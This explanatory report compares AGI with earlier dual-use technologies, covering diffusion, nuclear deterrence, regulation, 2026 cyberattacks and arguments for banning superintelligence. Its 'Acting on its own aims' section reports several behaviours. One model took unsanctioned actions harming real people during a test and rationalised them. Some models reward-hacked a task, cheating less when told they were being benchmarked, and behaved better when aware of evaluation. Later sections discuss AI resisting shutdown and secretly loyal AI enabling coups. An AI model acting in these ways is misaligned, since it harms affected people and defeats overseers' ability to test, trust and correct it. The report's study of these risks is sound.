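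Nobody has contained the harm that drones do in war. Controls on supply did not keep drones scarce, and defences have worked only until the other side adapted. Some of the harm would have happened anyway, since drones took over work that artillery used to do, but nobody knows how many of the soldiers killed by drones would otherwise have been killed by shells.

The clearest recent fall in civilian casualties followed a political decision, a temporary local ceasefire in the Kherson region. Casualties there were lower in October 2026 than in previous months, and UN monitors think the ceasefire may be part of the reason. While it held, they documented no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, though mines continued to injure or kill people.

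## The case that AGI would follow the pattern of earlier technologies

Cheap drones changed the fighting in Ukraine within about two years because soldiers could learn to fly them quickly and both armies wanted them badly. Most technologies with many uses have spread much more slowly, and scholars who expect AI to be manageable often base their argument on that slower pace.

The argument starts from the difference between inventing something and using it. A model that can draft contracts changes little until a company turns it into a product, lawyers learn when to trust it and law firms reorganise their work. Courts and insurers may also have to change their rules. All this can take decades, even if the models improve much faster, and meanwhile people can see what goes wrong and correct it. This last claim is the weakest part of the argument, because the extra time helps only if people use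 it to make corrections, and some kinds of harm may not depend on institutions adopting the technology.

### From invention to diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish four stages. The table's examples and measures come from slides of the same title that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

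| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies build products with it | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps professionals |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys of use |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and habits adjust | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics |

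Each stage has its own speed limits. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each version had to be safe enough for the road before it could collect more data. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it from text.

Caution slows adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more ambitious tool, from the medical records company Epic, was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it could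 flag cases that doctors had already recognized.

User numbers can also overstate how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried one on any given day.

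The medical and criminal justice examples are convincing, but they come from fields where people have strong reasons to be careful. Programmers took up AI much faster. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote speech to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that their own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt. Past lags also depended partly on how long people took to redesign their work, and an AGI could by definition do some of that redesigning.

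Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which limits its use for comparisons with bombs and drones. For civilian accidents, they think nuclear power is a better parallel than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that cut corners on safety. This is true of most reactor accidents, but Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and a faulty AI agent could do damage abroad within seconds.

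### Electricity and the balance of power

The historical evidence comes largely from electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains took about 40 years to appear fully. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, which saved them little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of production. They also had to hire and train workers differently, and they learned how by experiment.

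The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies this pattern to international power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Contrary to a common view, he thinks a country pulls ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by dominating the newest industries. Spreading it this widely takes large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

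In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and manufacturers in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In Ding's account, these changes contributed more to America's rise than electricity, whose main gains came later. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its success in consumer electronics and memory chips. It did not, partly because American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed warfare over decades, through many applications rather than one decisive weapon.

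If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build AGI might gain less from being first than talk of a race implies. A rival with better training and more adaptable companies could overtake it. But Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions, a small sample, and all three shifted or threatened to shift power on a large scale. Even a slow change can badly harm the people who lose from it.

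Nuclear weapons did not follow the pattern either. The United States used the bomb about three years after the Manhattan Project began, and did not have to reorganise its economy around the weapon first. The comparison with electricity is therefore less reassuring if a single military use of AGI could be decisive.

### Would AGI end nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence because an attacker would have to get so much right. A state would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to block nearly every one that survived. To destroy them all, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and then make thousands of steps work on the first attempt. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of them all working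 would be only about 37 per cent. Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker would not know its chance of success because it could not test the whole plan.

A near-perfect missile defence would not be enough to prevent a nuclear attack, because a state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Governments could guard against hacking by isolating their nuclear command systems more thoroughly from other networks.

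Fearon compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but American superiority has not forced it to give up its bombs. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed state like North Korea.

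This seems right for states with well-protected nuclear forces, at least once they have had time to adjust. Fearon admits that the adjustment could be dangerous, because governments might build more weapons or loosen control over them. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects that an early lead in AGI could help an attacker take territory from them. Some of these countries might then want a bomb more than they do now.

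Fearon worries more about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, because deterrence may not restrain people who have no territory or population to lose. He thinks that if AGI let anyone make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would obviously try. He also expects propaganda by small groups to become more effective and to weaken the trust that governments need to respond.

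Such groups have had serious difficulty making and delivering biological weapons on a large scale. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty, and the slow reorganisation of companies would offer no protection against it. Fearon hopes the United States and China will cooperate against this threat, as the superpowers did against nuclear proliferation. But he expects this to be harder, because biology has so many beneficial uses and forbidden work is difficult to detect.

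### Governing AI sector by sector

Michael Horowitz, who also studied the spread of drones, and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that nuclear comparisons raise false hopes of control. They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They think chips do not meet that condition, because chips can be smuggled, algorithms are improving and Chinese companies may learn to make equivalents. Export controls can gain time, but a government still has to decide how to use it.

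Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so negotiators have no obvious threshold to defend. They would instead build on bodies that already oversee particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medicines and the International Civil Aviation Organization for air travel. National regulators already cover bank loans, consumer products and weapons testing, whether or not AI is involved.

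Leaving AI to existing sector regulators would work well for many products. An aviation regulator knows far more about autopilots than a new AI agency would, and it can refuse to approve one. This approach is harder to apply to harms that fall outside any sector. If someone at home uses a general-purpose model to design a pathogen, no aviation or banking regulator will be able to stop it.

Horowitz and Kahn also go too far in saying that AI has no counterpart to fissile material. Chips are an imperfect counterpart, but American controls have probably kept China short of them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they consider the idea vague and unproven.

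### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to regulate how people use AI. Their central proposal in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and keep functioning. They take the idea from legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who contrast it with assessing risks in advance, setting precautionary limits, and making companies pay for damage afterwards.

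Fraudulent email shows how this would work. A marketing firm and a thief could ask a model for the same persuasive message. Training the model to refuse would block honest customers, and thieves could disguise their requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing whether a customer used AI.

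Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for rejecting nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training costs fell. Nonproliferation would also leave a few companies in control. If most software relied on the same model, one flaw could affect all of it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. Fewer researchers would be able to study the models.

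They acknowledge that publishing model weights spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but makes a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harms, restricts companies that did not cause them or bypasses normal lawmaking. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so withholding the best models would gain no more time than that.

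Proponents' main precedent is software that searches for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But the transition was rough. Around 2000, teenagers were able to take down some of the largest shopping sites.

A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it, so resilience and delay can work together. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that testing a model before its release could give defenders time to prepare. Resilience is a weaker answer to a threat that could kill millions of people the first time it succeeds. A company can repair its software after an attack, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

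### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Since 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusions. In their guide, they admitted they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast. People started using the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared, but a new AI capability reaches hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that most people take a long time to change how they work.

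They have also separated two arguments that readers often treated as one. They expect gradual effects on jobs because AI diffuses slowly. Slow diffusion does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up.

The original essay said that controlling AI would not require drastic policies. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, since the first was mainly about restrictions on AI, but the second makes adaptation sound much harder.

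The most important qualification concerns AI that improves itself. The guide conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. This condition makes the thesis harder to test, because its supporters could treat any sudden change as the exception. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds that the economic evidence so far fits the thesis but shares that doubt about the future. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the thesis more fully, including the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

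### Jobs and users in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

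That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, on work much closer to a real job than an exam is. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed the wide gap between test scores and useful work, and part of that gap has been closing quickly. The index does not measure whether clients are replacing freelancers. A project with a written brief and a finished product also leaves out much of an ordinary job, such as dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. The best agent still fails on nearly six projects in ten, so a client has to check everything it produces.

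More than a billion people now use AI, roughly one in eight worldwide. This shows that cost and access are no longer much of a barrier to trying it, only four years after ChatGPT appeared. The figure doesn't measure how much people use AI or for what, since it counts someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That rules out mass unemployment from AI so far, although hiring had stalled. But the rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it doesn't measure pay. Even with a low overall rate, there could be serious job losses in particular groups, such as young workers in the most exposed occupations.

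Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in a normal month. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it leaves out any hiring they avoided by using AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend. Some of those jobs will end when the building slows, so this construction may be hiding part of AI's effect on employment.

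The contrast between the index and the unemployment rate is good evidence that a lag exists, but not of how long it will last. Four years after Edison's station opened, electricity had done little for factory productivity either. People who expect AGI to cause a sudden break would also expect low unemployment beforehand, so the current rate hardly helps in choosing between the two views.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions is easier to check. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They assumed that people were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. In September 2026, according to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. In a separate comparison, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found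 a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but a clear lead for the bots would contradict it.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks tested resilience harder that autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the rate in the spring, though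 not all the breaches involved AI.

The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing defences still work against AI. However, the agency could judge only the attacks it knew about, and its finding also means that many organisations had not taken ordinary precautions. The use of open models suggests that restricting the best models would not have stopped many of these attackers, although stricter checks on customers might have hindered those who bought resold access.

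AI has helped defenders find software flaws much faster than they can repair them. People had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the share attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

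Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so by that count maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. The backlog does not directly measure danger, because some reports were probably recent and some flaws may matter little, but it does show that finding flaws is easier than fixing them.

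Repairs also carry risks. In November the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on hurried patching, the Associated Press reported. An attacker can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, while a hospital has to check that an update won't disable its equipment. Institutions move slowly, which gives workers time to adapt, but in security it gives attackers an advantage.

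Kapoor and Narayanan propose that governments pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They think this would cost far less than enforcing nonproliferation. They concede that the US government has so far done little of this, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order.

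## The case that AGI would be a different kind of technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about a technology that people choose to adopt, learn to use and correct when it goes wrong. Many of their critics think AGI would change too fast for people to do this, or would not stay under human direction. These critics point to differences between AGI and earlier dual-use technologies, including fission and drones. Some already show in today's models, while others are still predictions.

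### Acting on its own aims

For Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, the central difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is that a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. He writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, which cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at everything, could do all three. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that nuclear security means controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also means controlling the system itself.

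An AI would be dangerous in this way if it kept working towards something its owners did not want and got around the obstacles they put up, even if it had no feelings or consciousness.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often justified its actions by arguing, on poor grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people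 would be harmed. Models from other companies gave similar results. Citing such incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety report on the model.

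Mythos 5.2 seems to notice that it is being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models do. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made in 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

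A small outside experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

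None of this settles whether such systems have aims of their own. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model recognises many of the tests, and a model that breaks rules to finish its task may only be pursuing the user's goal too single-mindedly. Sceptics can reply that a model that breaks rules is a faulty product, which its maker can repair like any other. But unlike a stuck valve in a nuclear plant, an AI might work better when an inspector is watching.

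### Running in thousands of copies

After bombing Nagasaki, the United States had no finished bombs left and expected the next to be ready about a week later. Once someone has trained an AI model, copies of it are no longer scarce. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If each copy needed eight, the developer could run 12,500 copies on the training cluster as soon as training ended. The first AGI would therefore probably arrive as a large workforce. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that code can also be copied and concealed in ways that missiles and fissile material cannot.

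Extra copies help most with work that they can divide into parts and check. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a computer can check each part of a proof immediately, so one success among thousands of failures is enough. For example, OpenAI's models could verify their own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody can check a business plan or a peace treaty this way, so success in mathematics does not show that a large team of copies could run a company or a government.

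Another limit is the computing power needed to run a model, even though copying one is cheap. Ten thousand agents need a lot of chips and electricity, so a thief who copied a model onto a portable drive could not run that many. This limits criminals more than the companies and governments that own the largest data centres.

### Speeding up its own development

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, whereas nuclear reactors did not design better reactors. If each generation of AI helps build the next one sooner, progress could accelerate sharply. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, mentions economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months.

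METR has also looked for such acceleration inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

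METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

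Doubling the speed once is a big change, but a runaway process requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. If AI's capability, on some scale, first took a year to double, the next doubling would have to take less than a year.

| Each later doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent less time than the one before | 3.2 years |
| The same time | 10 years |
| 10 per cent more time than the one before | 16 years |

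AI assistance makes the outcome in the first row more likely, while the outcome in the last row becomes more likely as researchers solve the easy problems and are left with harder ones. METR's estimate measures how fast the models are improving now, not how much each gain contributes to the next, so it does not show which effect will be stronger.

Some parts of research may also be hard to speed up. If AI made four fifths of a laboratory's work ten times as fast, but the remaining fifth was waiting for training runs to finish, the laboratory as a whole would work only about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it no more than five times as fast.

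In a pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. There is less agreement about whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the newer model had not crossed it either.

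The slow diffusion of AI through the economy offers little reassurance here, because a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is trained. Speed would also matter for Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, since states would need time to adjust. The deterrent value of submarines, for example, depends on their being hard to find. OpenAI has published a paper on international security that considers a century of military science happening every decade. At that pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, military science would be fifty years beyond the level normally expected by the end of that submarine's life.

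### Replacing the people who might refuse

Governments and armies need many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Nuclear weapons also need scientists, engineers and crews, and a few of those crews may have helped prevent a war.

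An AGI could by definition do most of the cognitive work of officials, analysts and officers, and with enough robots and drones it could do some of the soldiers' work too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a small group could then take over a country without the support such groups have always needed. They worry particularly about AI systems that obey one leader or have secret loyalties.

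This difference is the most speculative, since no government has replaced its army or civil service with AI. Even in Ukraine, a person chooses the target in most drone attacks. The best AI agent still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and people still have to maintain power stations and chip factories. Governments could also require AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and buy them from several companies so that no single person controlled them all, but they would have to do both in advance. Soldiers can refuse an order that nobody foresaw, whereas an AI's refusal depends largely on its training.

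### If anyone could make a nuclear weapon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his scenario, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current. No government could have kept those materials from everybody. A few people in any large population would be angry, deluded or malicious enough to use the method, so cities would probably not have survived for long.

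Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody knows how to undo an invention. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police cannot reliably prevent crimes, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and some people or states will do terrible things even if they harm themselves by doing so.

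The number of people who have the capability matters a great deal. If *N* independent actors each have a chance *p* of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose, for illustration, that nine governments have a capability, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 0.9 per cent a year. If a million people have the capability, the chance is 63 per cent, even if each person's chance is only one in a million. A capability that is tolerable among a few states could therefore be disastrous in everybody's hands.

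Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He considers how much stronger global governance and extremely thorough policing could protect such a world, and imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. These measures are unattractive, and he acknowledges that a government could use such a system for tyranny. A critic can fairly say that this might be worse than a risk nobody has shown to exist. The thought experiment also assumes there is no defence, but people can develop vaccines against an engineered pathogen and repair faulty software.

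Physics, rather than governance, seems to explain why no terrorist has had a nuclear bomb. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, wanted nuclear weapons and bought land in Australia, where it looked for uranium. It never came close to building a bomb, and in 1995 it used nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people. No treaty would have restrained a group like that if glass and metal had been enough to make a bomb.

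But about two dozen states could build the bomb and have not done so, and their own interests, alliances, the NPT and fear of sanctions explain this much better than physics does. Physics limited the problem to a few dozen governments, which other governments could watch, threaten and bargain with. It also made their bomb programmes slow and fairly visible, which gave inspections a chance of working.

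Frontier AI models are still so difficult to build that only a few companies can do it. While that remains true, governance could work much as it did for states with nuclear technology. But AI models have become cheaper to train much faster than uranium has become easier to enrich, so small groups may later be able to build models with the same capabilities. Governments would then have to rely on defences, or on having prevented anyone from developing the method.

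### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for rival states to restrain one another without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, says that under MAIM any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance faces "the threat of preventive sabotage".

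The reasoning is that a state would find a rival's superintelligence intolerable, whether the rival used it to dominate others or lost control of it. It would therefore act before the project succeeded:

1. Its spies would watch the rival's AI projects.
2. If one seemed close to superintelligence, it would covertly sabotage the work, for example by interfering with a training run.
3. If that failed, it would openly attack the project's data centres or power supply with cyber weapons.
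4. As a last resort, it would bomb the data centres.

Because each side would expect this, neither would start such a project. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the major powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to state in advance what would provoke each step, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

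MAIM depends on data centres being visible and vulnerable. They are fairly visible now, since the largest ones use as much electricity as a small city. But a government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its facilities, put them underground or spread the work over many sites. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage attacks on AGI projects, and MAIM would stop working if states adopted these measures.

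A state would also struggle to know when to act. The Modern War Institute article points out that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington doubted it. No comparable method would detect the moment when an AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A state could attack too late or bomb an ordinary commercial project by mistake.

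Under MAIM, a state would attack before its rival has attacked, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after a nuclear attack has begun. That makes MAIM more like the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants. Those strikes did serious damage, but they also stopped inspectors from keeping track of the uranium, and Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States could. Sabotage might also only delay a rival that had kept copies of its models elsewhere.

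MAIM is a plausible explanation of why a government might hesitate to announce a crash programme, but it is much less convincing as a stable system. It would work best against one enormous project that everybody could see, and would work less well as training became cheaper.

### Racing and cut corners

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same collection that competition itself is the danger. Companies and countries expect large benefits from being first to build a more capable AI, and safety work takes time, so each has a reason to do less of it. As evidence, Brundage says that AI companies sometimes tested a finished model for many months in the past, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all state in their published safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

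Events since then partly support Brundage. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic bypassed the British institute's tests for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), from the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. But companies have sometimes been cautious too. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from wide release in April because of its cyberattack capabilities, and the UK institute tested Mythos 5.2 before release.

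Brundage also forecast that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply but are still far from that level, with about thirteen months left before the deadline.

Kreps takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that rivals miscalculate when neither knows for a long period how far the other has got, so faster progress in the open might be safer than slow progress in secret. She assumes that governments can see roughly how large their rivals' training runs are and how those rivals' models perform. That is a big assumption in a race, because competition reduces openness. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's report because it could have helped other developers.

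The superpowers also raced to build nuclear weapons, and they took terrible risks in doing so. The race to build AGI differs in that the competitors are mainly companies, which need customers and usually earn nothing from a model they keep to themselves.

### Who decides to release a model

The American president has sole authority to order the use of the country's nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares this authority with that of AI executives such as Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions. The harm would be less direct, because it would come from people who misused the model later. Gibbons finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear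 states require more than one person to agree.

Gibbons also quotes two experts in *Foreign Affairs* who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful general-purpose technology. The closest parallel is probably Atoms for Peace, the American programme that began spreading research reactors and nuclear knowledge in the 1950s. Some of that help later contributed to weapons programmes. But each reactor went to a known government, which needed fuel and could be asked to accept inspectors. A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who has them and can't get them back.

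The point is strongest for published weights, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and a government can make it do so. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. Company heads therefore don't decide entirely alone, although in this case the government stepped in only after the release.

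Private development is also partly a political choice. Companies such as DuPont and General Electric built much of the American nuclear complex, but Congress gave the government control of it in 1946, and private ownership of fissile material became legal only in 1964. Congress could in principle do something similar with the largest AI systems, but it would be starting much later in the technology's development. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

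### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

If AGI differs from nuclear technology in these ways, it may need stricter control than nuclear technology ever had, as Miotti, who runs ControlAI, concludes. Governments could tolerate nuclear weapons because people decided whether to use them. A superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so Miotti thinks no country could safely own one and every country should want a ban. Countries that joined the ban would forbid development at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build a superintelligence. The narrow supply chain for chips makes the ban enforceable now, but perhaps not for many more years.

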